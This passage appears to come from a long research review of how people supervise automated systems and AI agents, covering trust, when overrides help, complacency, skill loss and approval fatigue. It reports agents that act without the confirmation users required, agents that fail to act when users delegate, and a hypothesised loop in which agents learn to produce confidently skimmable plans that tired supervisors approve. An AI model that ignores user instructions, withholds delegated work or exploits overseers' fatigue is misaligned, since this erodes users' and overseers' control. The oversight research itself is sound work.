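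Mangalindan and Srivastava tested a version that also estimates how absorbed the supervisor is in her own task. On hard trials, the robot asks for help when she seems to be neglecting that task, since this suggests she is watching the robot closely and may interrupt. If she is busy with her task, it asks only when her trust seems low. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and total interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Only five people took part, so the test mainly shows that the method can work.

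### When every outcome is correct

The robot studies can't fully separate the effect of handover patterns on trust from the effect of performance, because a robot that asks more also fails less. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) kept every outcome correct and varied only whether the agent asked before acting. *Proactive* agents start useful work without a request, so they must often decide whether to check with the user first.

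Thirty students and professionals read four logs, each covering a simulated week with an agent, and imagined that they were the user. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On day 4, it adds one without asking and reports what it did. Both sessions are scheduled at a free time and cover the right material. In other logs, the user has told the agent to act without asking. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7.

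Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent went from following the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it followed them again. In the sequence where the agent complied, then didn't, then complied again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate, at 4.71 out of 5, but had doubts about what it would do next time.

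Asking too much also lowered trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent because it kept seeking approval after the user had told it not to. But people were more forgiving of unnecessary questions than of unauthorised actions. Oh and colleagues asked participants to choose between an agent that respected the user's wishes but made small mistakes and one that did perfect work but ignored them. When the user had required approval, participants chose the respectful agent in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had fully delegated the task, they chose it in only 15% and usually preferred the agent that asked needlessly but did perfect work.

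So the same question can maintain trust with one user and lower it with another, depending on what each has asked for. This suggests that handovers don't have a fixed effect on trust. It also complicates the advice from the robot studies, because a coding agent that asks for clarification more often when it thinks its user distrusts it could lose more trust if that user has told it to get on with the work.

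The experiment separates the effect of the pattern from that of a correct result, but not from that of performance in a wider sense, because following instructions is part of an agent's job. Someone who trusts an agent less after it ignores an explicit instruction is arguably responding to how well it performed. To test whether asking matters by itself, researchers would need users who had expressed no preference.

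The participants also only read about the agent and had no calendar at stake. The logs repeated the user's instruction so clearly that participants could probably guess what the researchers were testing. The result may therefore exaggerate how strongly a busy user would react. But the mismatch is probably common. Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of language models and agent software with simulated users, and the agents went as far as the user wanted, and no further, in only 36% to 54% of cases. When the simulated user wanted the agent to act by itself, the agent made no valid attempt to do so in 77% of cases.

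### An experiment that would separate cause from effect

To find out whether taking over lowers trust, researchers would have to assign takeovers instead of letting people choose them. Suppose participants supervise a simulated robot with a fixed success rate of 75%. On randomly selected trials, the experimenter sends them a message to take over before the robot finishes. One group receives this message on 5% of trials and another on 40%, and both know that the selection is random. Participants then can't infer anything about the robot from the message, and their prior doubts don't cause the takeovers.

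Half of each group would afterwards see a replay of what the robot would have done, so the evidence about its ability would be the same however often people took over. If trust depends only on that evidence, replay viewers in both groups should trust the robot equally. If the 40% group trusts it less even with replays, taking over must itself lower trust. A difference that appears only without replays would mean that takeovers affect trust by hiding evidence of the robot's ability.

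Following an instruction to take over may feel different from choosing to interrupt, because the decision isn't the supervisor's own. Researchers could address this by offering a randomly chosen group a small bonus for each interruption and telling them it is for practice, which should make them interrupt more for a reason unrelated to the robot. Comparing everyone offered the bonus, including those who ignored it, with everyone else would show whether the extra interruptions change trust. To test whether it matters who starts the handover, a third group could take over at the robot's request, on the same trials as the group that follows the experimenter's message.

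The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Trust ratings in the German simulator typically varied by about one point from person to person, and the dip after the first takeover request was about a quarter of a point. Detecting a lasting difference of that size between two groups would take roughly 250 people in each.

Participants would also have to rate their trust before and after each takeover, because other ways of measuring it aren't yet good enough. Ayoub and colleagues used heart rate, skin response and eye movements to predict whether a driver's trust rating was 5 or higher. Their predictions were right 81.6% of the time, but always guessing "5 or higher" would have been right 78% of the time. Language models are no substitute for participants either. When Oh and colleagues had models rate how much a user would trust an agent, the ratings closely followed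 the quality of the agent's work and were only weakly related to whether it had respected the user's wishes.

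## Whether overrides improve the result

An override can make the work worse even if it leaves trust intact. Overrides help only if the supervisor does better on the cases she overrides than the agent would have, and by enough to justify her effort. The agent's average record isn't enough to judge this, because the cases she chooses to override may not be typical.

### The break-even rule

A supervisor might override 60% of an agent's errors and 10% of its correct actions. If the agent errs on 100 of 1,000 tasks, she overrides 60 errors and 90 correct actions. The agent was right in 90 of these 150 cases, or 60%, so her overrides improve the result only if her own actions are right in more than 60% of them.

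With a better agent that errs on only 2% of tasks, the same habits would lead her to override 12 errors and 98 correct actions. The agent was right in 89% of these cases, so her overrides improve the result only if she gets more than 89% of them right. The table assumes she gets 80% right.

| Agent's error rate | Overrides per 1,000 tasks | Of these, agent would have got right | Of these, supervisor gets right | Errors without her | Errors with her |
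|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 250 | 70 | 200 | 300 | 170 |
| 10% | 150 | 90 | 120 | 100 | 70 |
| 2% | 110 | 98 | 88 | 20 | 30 |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row, but she cuts the weakest agent's errors by nearly half and increases the strongest agent's errors by 50%. A company that upgrades its agent could therefore fail to notice that its supervisor has started to make results worse, because she would still catch 60% of the agent's errors and could point to each one.

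The overrides also have to be worth her time. In the middle row, 150 overrides prevent 30 errors, or one error for every five overrides. If an override takes ten minutes, preventing an error has to be worth more than 50 minutes of her time, plus a share of the time she spends looking at the 850 tasks she leaves alone.

Overrides are riskier when the decision is yes or no, because reversing a correct decision, such as rightly refusing a loan, always produces an error. The supervisor therefore can't get 80% of her overrides right if most of them reverse correct decisions. With the agent that is wrong 10% of the time, she would fix 60 decisions and spoil 90. She would improve the result only if the agent were wrong more than one time in seven.

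This rule is hard to apply to real work because a firm that follows its manager's choice rarely learns how the algorithm's choice would have turned out. The field studies differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The typical worker left after 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. After the firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

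The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while leaving a better-rated applicant unhired. A manager's exception rate was this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. The rate averaged 22% across the 445 managers. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above the average hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

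The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They needed this check because the data did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would seem to have overruled the test. The researchers also compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the manager passed over and then hired in a later month. The passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellow ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison may make the test look slightly better than it is, since applicants who eventually got a job were probably better than those who never did.

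At the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they do not appear to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

Managers chose how often to override, so the study shows that frequent overriders did worse than others, but it doesn't show that zero overrides would be best. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs or where people work in teams.

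Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, came closer to measuring what would have happened without the overrides. They studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. By law, these judges should release most defendants while keeping down *misconduct* (missing a court date or getting arrested again). An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

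Some judges override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from errors in judging risk, the researchers compared each judge's results with those expected if the algorithm released the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 commit misconduct. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides added two cases of misconduct.

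She detained some of those 80, and nobody can see what they would have done if released. But defendants came before judges more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone below that score.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

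The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The good judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

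Courts would not necessarily do better if judges overrode less. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. Political pressure probably removes good overrides as well as bad ones.

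### Merchants and demand planners

Stores allow a cleaner test, because a company can follow its algorithm in some and its staff in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car-parts retailer. A tool recommended removing products from particular stores, and merchants could override it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and let the merchants decide in the rest.

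The merchants' overrides reduced profits by 5.77%. The overrides lost money on mature and declining products but made money on products whose sales were still growing. A tool has little sales history to work from when a product is new, but a merchant may know which cars have started to need the part.

A second experiment at a spare-parts chain gave the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' changes raised profits by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. These merchants changed a sales forecast, which the algorithm then used to decide how much stock to hold, whereas merchants in the earlier experiment overruled the final decision. Changing the forecast lets merchants contribute what they know about demand while the algorithm weighs storage costs against lost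 sales. That may explain the difference in results, but the two experiments also covered different decisions and products, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

The gains from overrides came from the products that had been most profitable the year before. In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues divide the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the previous year's gross profit. The top group accounted for 66% of the total gain from overrides. The top three accounted for 107%, because overrides lost money in several of the lower groups. The company could have had merchants review only the top 30% of products and earned slightly more than it did by letting them change anything. The researchers picked out these groups after seeing the results, so a second trial might show a smaller benefit. The merchants may also have taken more care over the products that mattered most.

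The appendix also gives a break-even rule for forecasts. If a forecast is 10 units too high, any cut of less than 20 units brings it closer to actual demand. A larger cut makes it worse, and so does any increase. Over many forecasts, let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the change the merchant makes. The variance of the final error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The merchant's changes always add the second term. They reduce the total only if they run against the algorithm's errors strongly enough for the third term to outweigh it, which requires

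cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*).

For the changes to improve the forecasts, at least half of each unit of change must, on average, correct a real error. For these merchants, the variance of the changes was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065. The size of the covariance divided by the variance is 0.87, well above the threshold of one half. A merchant who knows something useful but overreacts to it could fall below one half and make the forecasts worse.

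The largest body of evidence comes from *demand planners*, who adjust computer forecasts of how much a company will sell. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

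Planners made many of these adjustments. In an earlier paper on the project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) report that a food company adjusted 92% of its forecasts, a drug company 63%, and a retailer with far more products to forecast between 8% and 14%. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, the drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time, or half a full-time job. Small adjustments that don't improve accuracy also take up some of that time.

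More recent evidence is less favourable to the planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Large downward changes again did best. Planners showed little sign of making good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts afterwards for the planners' usual bias made them more accurate.

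### People and AI in controlled experiments

All the algorithms in these field studies, including the 2025 ones, were narrow statistical tools that turned a fixed set of inputs into a score, a forecast or a stock recommendation. A language-model agent can read a customer's email or the plan for next month's promotion, so its supervisor may have less to add than a merchant does. But an agent that takes hundreds of steps can go wrong in ways that a sales forecast can't, and a person may spot some of these errors immediately. The percentages from shops and courts are therefore a poor guide to how often overrides of such agents succeed, though the break-even rule still applies.

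Laboratory experiments cover a wider range of AI systems and tasks. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

This average includes both gains and losses, in a pattern that fits the break-even rule. Combining people with AI improved the result when people were better at the task and made it worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating something, such as text, than at making decisions. A person who edits a draft can keep the good parts, whereas someone who overturns a correct yes-or-no decision replaces it with a wrong one.

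A human and an AI working together can fail to beat the better of the two working alone and still improve on what people do alone. In many of the experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the decision, which isn't the same as supervising an agent that acts by itself. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before companies widely used agents that work alone for long periods.

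A person who is worse than an agent overall can still improve its results by handling the right cases. Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter (2022) tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* by having people and an AI classify images. Either people chose which images to hand to the AI, or the AI handed people the images it had classified with low confidence. The AI was better than the people, and the combined result beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which images to hand over. This worked even when the people were poor at the task.

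People tried to keep the images they could classify and hand the rest to the AI. This strategy is sensible, but they chose badly because they were poor judges of which images they could classify, not because they disliked the AI. The researchers call this a lack of *metaknowledge*, or knowledge of what one knows.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of cases matters. An AI sorts 100 images. It sorts 80 with high confidence and gets 90% of those right, and it gets 40% of the other 20 right, for a total of 80 correct. A person gets 65% right on any kind of image. If the AI passes her the 20 low-confidence images, the total rises to 85. If she instead chooses 20 images she feels confident about to sort herself, and her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, the total falls to 77.

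An override requires the same judgement, because the supervisor has to compare her chance of being right with the agent's in each case. This favours requests for help from the agent over interruptions by the supervisor, provided the agent's uncertainty predicts its errors well, as the sorting program's did. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help when it most needs it.

### What good overrides have in common

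The best-supported feature of good overrides is that they use *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the algorithm lacks. Such information explains why merchants did well with growing products, and the best 10% of judges seem to have used it too. But having extra information is not enough, because the weaker judges also had it and it made their decisions worse. In laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues reviewed in 2006, adjustments also tended to help when a forecaster had reliable news of an event missing from the program's data, such as a sales promotion. Forecasters still made changes without such news, partly because they saw patterns in random variation.

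Large, deliberate changes also did better than small ones, at least among demand planners. A planner who cuts a forecast by half has usually heard something specific, such as that a big customer is leaving, while one who trims it by 3% may only want to feel that she has done her job. A larger change therefore tends to have a better reason behind it, but telling planners to make bigger changes would not give them better reasons.

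This seems to conflict with the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people did least harm when they could adjust a model's forecasts only slightly. Participants in those experiments saw the same facts about each student that the model used, so limiting their changes mostly limited the damage. Demand planners, however, sometimes know about a promotion or a lost customer, and a tight limit would block their most useful corrections. To reduce the damage without blocking those corrections, a company could allow large changes but ask people to write down what information they have that the algorithm lacks. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, advises organisations to limit their adjustments.

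The evidence for prompt feedback is weaker. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their exceptions. Judges get one-sided feedback, because they may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release but can't find out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Merchants can see within weeks whether a product sells. The three groups' results roughly match the quality of their feedback, but the groups differ in so many other ways that this proves little. Feedback can also fail to change what people do. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, forecasters kept making unnecessary adjustments even though the screen showed them that these reduced their accuracy and lost them money.

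### Whether averages miss rare disasters

One argument for frequent overrides is that these averages leave out the events that matter most. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes two pricing programs that ran without supervision. One priced a textbook at $23 million. The other priced thousands of products at a penny, which led to losses of up to £100,000 for small sellers. An experiment lasting a few months in a normal year could easily miss such an event, and one penny-pricing accident might wipe out years of small gains from leaving the program alone.

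The break-even rule can account for this by weighting each error by the harm it does. The supervisor of the strongest agent in the first table added 10 errors per 1,000 tasks. Suppose one of that agent's 20 errors is a disaster. She catches it 60% of the time and then gets the task right 80% of the time, so she prevents 48% of disasters. Her overrides become worthwhile once a disaster does about 22 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Many real accidents would do at least that much harm, so the reply is sound in principle.

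It assumes that she catches disasters as reliably as ordinary errors and never causes one herself. The bail study gives some reason to doubt this. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for new violent crimes, and when they gave more weight to misconduct that does more harm to society. If the judges had been accepting more missed court dates to prevent the worst crimes, their overrides should have looked better on these measures.

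Fear of a disaster can cause bad overrides. The weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while free before trial. That case had almost no bearing on the next defendant, and the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. Similarly, a developer whose agent once deleted a folder might start rejecting harmless commands that have nothing to do with deleting files.

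The supervisor in the example could also prevent the disaster without her 98 mistaken overrides. If she stepped in only when an action could do serious harm, she would keep most of the protection and stop adding ordinary errors. Preventing some disasters doesn't require a person. A rule that blocks any price far below what the seller paid would stop a penny sale. People are more useful against harms that nobody thought to write a rule for. A supervisor watching for those may override the agent only once or twice in a thousand tasks, but she still has to recognize which tasks need it.

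## Whether people who seldom intervene can still do it well

A supervisor who steps in once or twice in a thousand tasks has to notice those tasks, understand what has gone wrong, and know what to do instead. While the agent works well, she gets little practice at any of this. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem for industrial plant operators and pilots. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

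Bainbridge argues that operators need more skill and a lighter workload than usual when they have to take over, because something unusual has probably gone wrong. Automation tends to leave them less skilled, because they no longer run the process by hand every day, and busier, because they have to correct their own clumsy actions. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

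If Bainbridge is right, a better agent can make its supervisor worse at stepping in, which is a serious objection to intervening rarely. But her argument covers lapses in attention, losing track of the situation, and losing the skill to do the task, and a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

### Lapsing attention

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people began missing things after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happened. She infers that an alarm must monitor the display instead, and asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

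Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch an automatic system's failures while busy with other work. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

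After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. Some of these routines were consistently poor, so steadiness seems to matter as well as high reliability. People may stop checking a machine once its performance becomes predictable, even if it isn't very good, so a supervisor could know an agent's success rate accurately and still miss its failures.

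When looking for malfunctions was the only task, people caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The half-hour limit may not apply here, because it concerns displays where almost nothing happens, and the simulation probably produced far more faults than a real aircraft does. In this experiment, people missed failures because they had other work to do. This is a problem for anyone who supervises an AI agent, because people usually delegate so they can do something else. A developer who only watched her agent might catch most of its mistakes, but she would gain little by delegating.

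According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't fix this.

People can also fail to act on a danger they are looking at. In a test-track study with Volvo cars, reported by Victor and colleagues in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), almost 30% of drivers let the car hit an object in its path even though they were looking at it. A system that only checked where they were looking would have classed them as attentive. The researchers attribute the collisions to drivers' wrong expectations about what the car would do.

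### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor may notice a failure at once and still respond slowly because she doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge explains that people who control a process by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have made from the raw readings, rather than the readings themselves, and need them for their next decisions. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

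The same can happen when a coding agent gets stuck after 45 minutes. The developer can see which files it has changed but may not know which solutions it tried and rejected, or why. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also report that developers became mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

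Researchers call the difficulty of resuming control after automation fails the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's decisions) help people with a navigation task, then made it fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with lower *situation awareness*, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant facts of a situation. They think the most likely reason for the lower awareness is that people had switched from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept.

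In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked systems by *degree of automation*, which is higher when a machine handles later stages of a task, such as deciding or acting, or does more of the work within a stage. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. An earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also found that people recovered less well if the machine had been carrying out the task for them.

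Full automation can still be better overall, despite these results. Suppose an agent fails on 3% of tasks, and its supervisor needs an extra hour to recover from each failure because she hasn't been following the work. That adds an average of 1.8 minutes per task, so full automation is worthwhile if it saves more than that. But a more reliable agent doesn't necessarily reduce the added time. If it fails on only 1% of tasks, but its supervisor has become so unfamiliar with the work that she needs three extra hours for each failure, the average is still 1.8 minutes.

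It is also uncertain how well the experiments predict what happens in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning think the 18 studies were reasonably chosen, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. They believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

Losing track matters less if the work can wait. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying while she works out what is wrong, whereas a developer can usually stop her agent and spend an hour reading its work. She loses that advantage if the agent is changing a payment system that customers are using.

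### Losing skill

Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so after a long time monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. If she then takes over and sees a strange reading, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own correction.

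Knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In 1983, former manual operators supervised many automated plants and could draw on their old skills, but Bainbridge points out that later generations would not have those skills.

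Mitchell and colleagues likewise worry that experienced users of AI agents may forget how to do the work and that beginners may never learn it. They cite studies that link the use of AI with weaker critical thinking, and initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. We can infer little from that evidence about whether those people could still recognise a bad essay, let alone take over from an agent. The laboratory experiments on attention can't settle the matter either. The 1993 experiment lasted two hours per person, long enough for attention to lapse but not for an established skill to disappear.

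Operators may themselves be aware that they could lose their skills if they seldom intervene. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She mentions this in discussing how much skill matters to people, partly because skilled operators know they could cope if they had to take over. The plant didn't need the operators to switch to manual, but doing so probably kept them in practice.

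### A short return to manual control

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a version of this idea. Participants spent three 30-minute sessions steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel while checking on an automatic system that monitored the engines.

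In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then returned it to the machine. In another, participants did this only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The remaining participants left the task to the machine throughout.

All the groups caught few of the machine's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. The two groups that then took manual control for ten minutes caught significantly more in the remaining 40 minutes or so of automation.

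This is direct evidence that some takeovers are useful even when the agent doesn't need help. The researchers scheduled the takeovers or triggered them by a rule, so participants' own doubts about the machine can't explain the improvement. An employer who judged each takeover only by whether the person did that work better than the agent would think these ten minutes were wasted, because the benefit came later.

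The experiment doesn't support taking over often, since participants worked by hand for only 10 of the 90 minutes. The improvement in the second group also suggests that people who are still monitoring well can skip the manual period. Because participants had no time to lose an established skill, the result concerns attention and perhaps awareness of the situation. It doesn't show that ten minutes of manual work will keep a pilot or a programmer competent for years.

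*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites six further studies in support of adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. The reported benefits include that people perform better, have better situation awareness and keep skills that would otherwise deteriorate. According to the paper, giving people too little to do can be as disastrous as giving them too much.

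The value of a planned takeover depends on how much it improves later checking. Suppose a developer's agent makes one serious mistake a week and she catches 30% of these before they do damage. If doing the work herself for an hour a week raised that to 50%, she would catch one more mistake every five weeks, for five hours of manual work. This would save time overall if repairing such a mistake took more than five hours. The actual break-even point is lower, because she also gets some work done in those hours.

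The benefit may not carry over fully to AI agents, because people in the simulation practised the same engine task they later supervised. An hour of writing code doesn't give a developer practice in reading an agent's plans or judging its commands, which supervision also involves. She might gain more from doing a task she was about to delegate and then comparing her solution with the agent's.

### Approval fatigue

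Agents often keep people involved by asking permission before they act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the volume of activity grows with the number of agents, and that people who get repeated requests scrutinize them less and less until they approve them by reflex. Mitchell and colleagues call this *approval fatigue*. Both works treat the effect as real, but neither measures it.

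Researchers could measure fatigue from repeated prompts by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous commands at random points in a working day and checking whether people refuse fewer of them after a hundred prompts than after ten. The high approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code doesn't measure this fatigue, since most commands probably deserve approval.

Too many prompts can reduce safety even if the supervisor never tires, because she runs out of time to read them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and she has ten minutes for its prompts. Reading one properly takes 30 seconds, so she can read 20 and has to approve the rest unread. The table assumes that a filter can pick out the riskier actions, and that when there are more prompts than she can read, she chooses which to read at random.

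| Prompts per day | Share she reads properly | Dangerous actions that trigger a prompt | Dangerous actions she reads about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (every action) | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

She examines eight times as many dangerous actions when the filter cuts the prompts by nine-tenths. This improvement depends entirely on which actions the filter selects. If it chose 20 at random, they would include only 10% of the dangerous ones, and she would do no better than if the agent asked about everything. Fatigue would make the result in the first row even worse, because she might stop reading even the 20 prompts she has time for.

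Approving a command also differs from ten minutes of manual control. The participants in the 1996 experiment had to do the engine task themselves, but a developer can click "approve" without understanding the command, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without noticing them. So a company that wants its staff to stay capable can't rely on how often an agent involves them.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's remedies

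Mitchell and colleagues argue that the current design of AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking a fast, dense stream of plans and commands. Many governance frameworks require people to understand a system and intervene when necessary, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that these frameworks seldom address whether anyone can do this at every decision.

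Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, which is plausible but which they don't claim to have observed. If a company counts approvals as successes when it trains an agent, a tired supervisor who approves a confident, easily skimmed plan rewards the agent for producing more like it. Supervisors then scrutinize the new plans even less, so their approvals are weaker evidence of whether the work was good.

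Their remedies fall into six groups, some for the companies that build agents and others for employers who use them.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The supervisor writes down her own answer before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and checks whether she catches them |
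| Training and exercises | She regularly does the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks, or alternates between assisted and unassisted work |
| Role design | Someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output approves it |

Mitchell and colleagues report no tests of their own. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work has the most direct experimental support, since they base it partly on the 1996 study. However, that study used a flight simulation rather than an AI agent. They take the idea of friction from earlier research on AI advice, and acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. People who dislike a safeguard may switch it off, as some experienced users already do with approval prompts.

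*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. This is a reason to doubt courses that teach people to read an agent's output sceptically. It is a weaker objection to having people do the task themselves, because that gives them practice and not just a warning.

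Two of the monitoring methods are new proposals. One tracks whether a supervisor asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's style changes as the supervisor tires. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for a decline in how often she disagrees with the agent, but this is hard to interpret because disagreement should decline if the agent improves and she notices, and will also decline if she stops paying attention. They warn that employers could misuse any of these records to judge staff performance. Staff might then reject good work just to look alert.

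Planted errors avoid the ambiguity, because the employer knows the right answer. Suppose an employer plants five errors and gives anyone who misses two or more a break or a period of manual work. A supervisor who catches half of all errors has an 81% chance of missing at least two, compared with 8% for one who catches nine in ten. Even with a small test, the employer could identify most of the people who had stopped checking.

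In the 1993 study, people monitored very well when they had nothing else to do, so the harm came from dividing their attention rather than from supervision itself. Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is therefore broader than the attention experiments support. An employer could give someone an uninterrupted half-hour to review an agent's finished work, instead of expecting her to watch it all day while doing another job.

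Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they say, whereas an agent asks her to approve actions partway through a plan she has to keep track of. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their argument is a fair reason not to wait for people to adapt, but some of their evidence that people are struggling comes from blog posts and online comments, which can't show how common the problem is.

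Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Planted errors carry the same risk. A company could reduce it by saying in advance that some errors are deliberate and pointing out each one after the review, so that supervisors don't count these errors against the agent.

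## Whether users of AI agents learn when to step in

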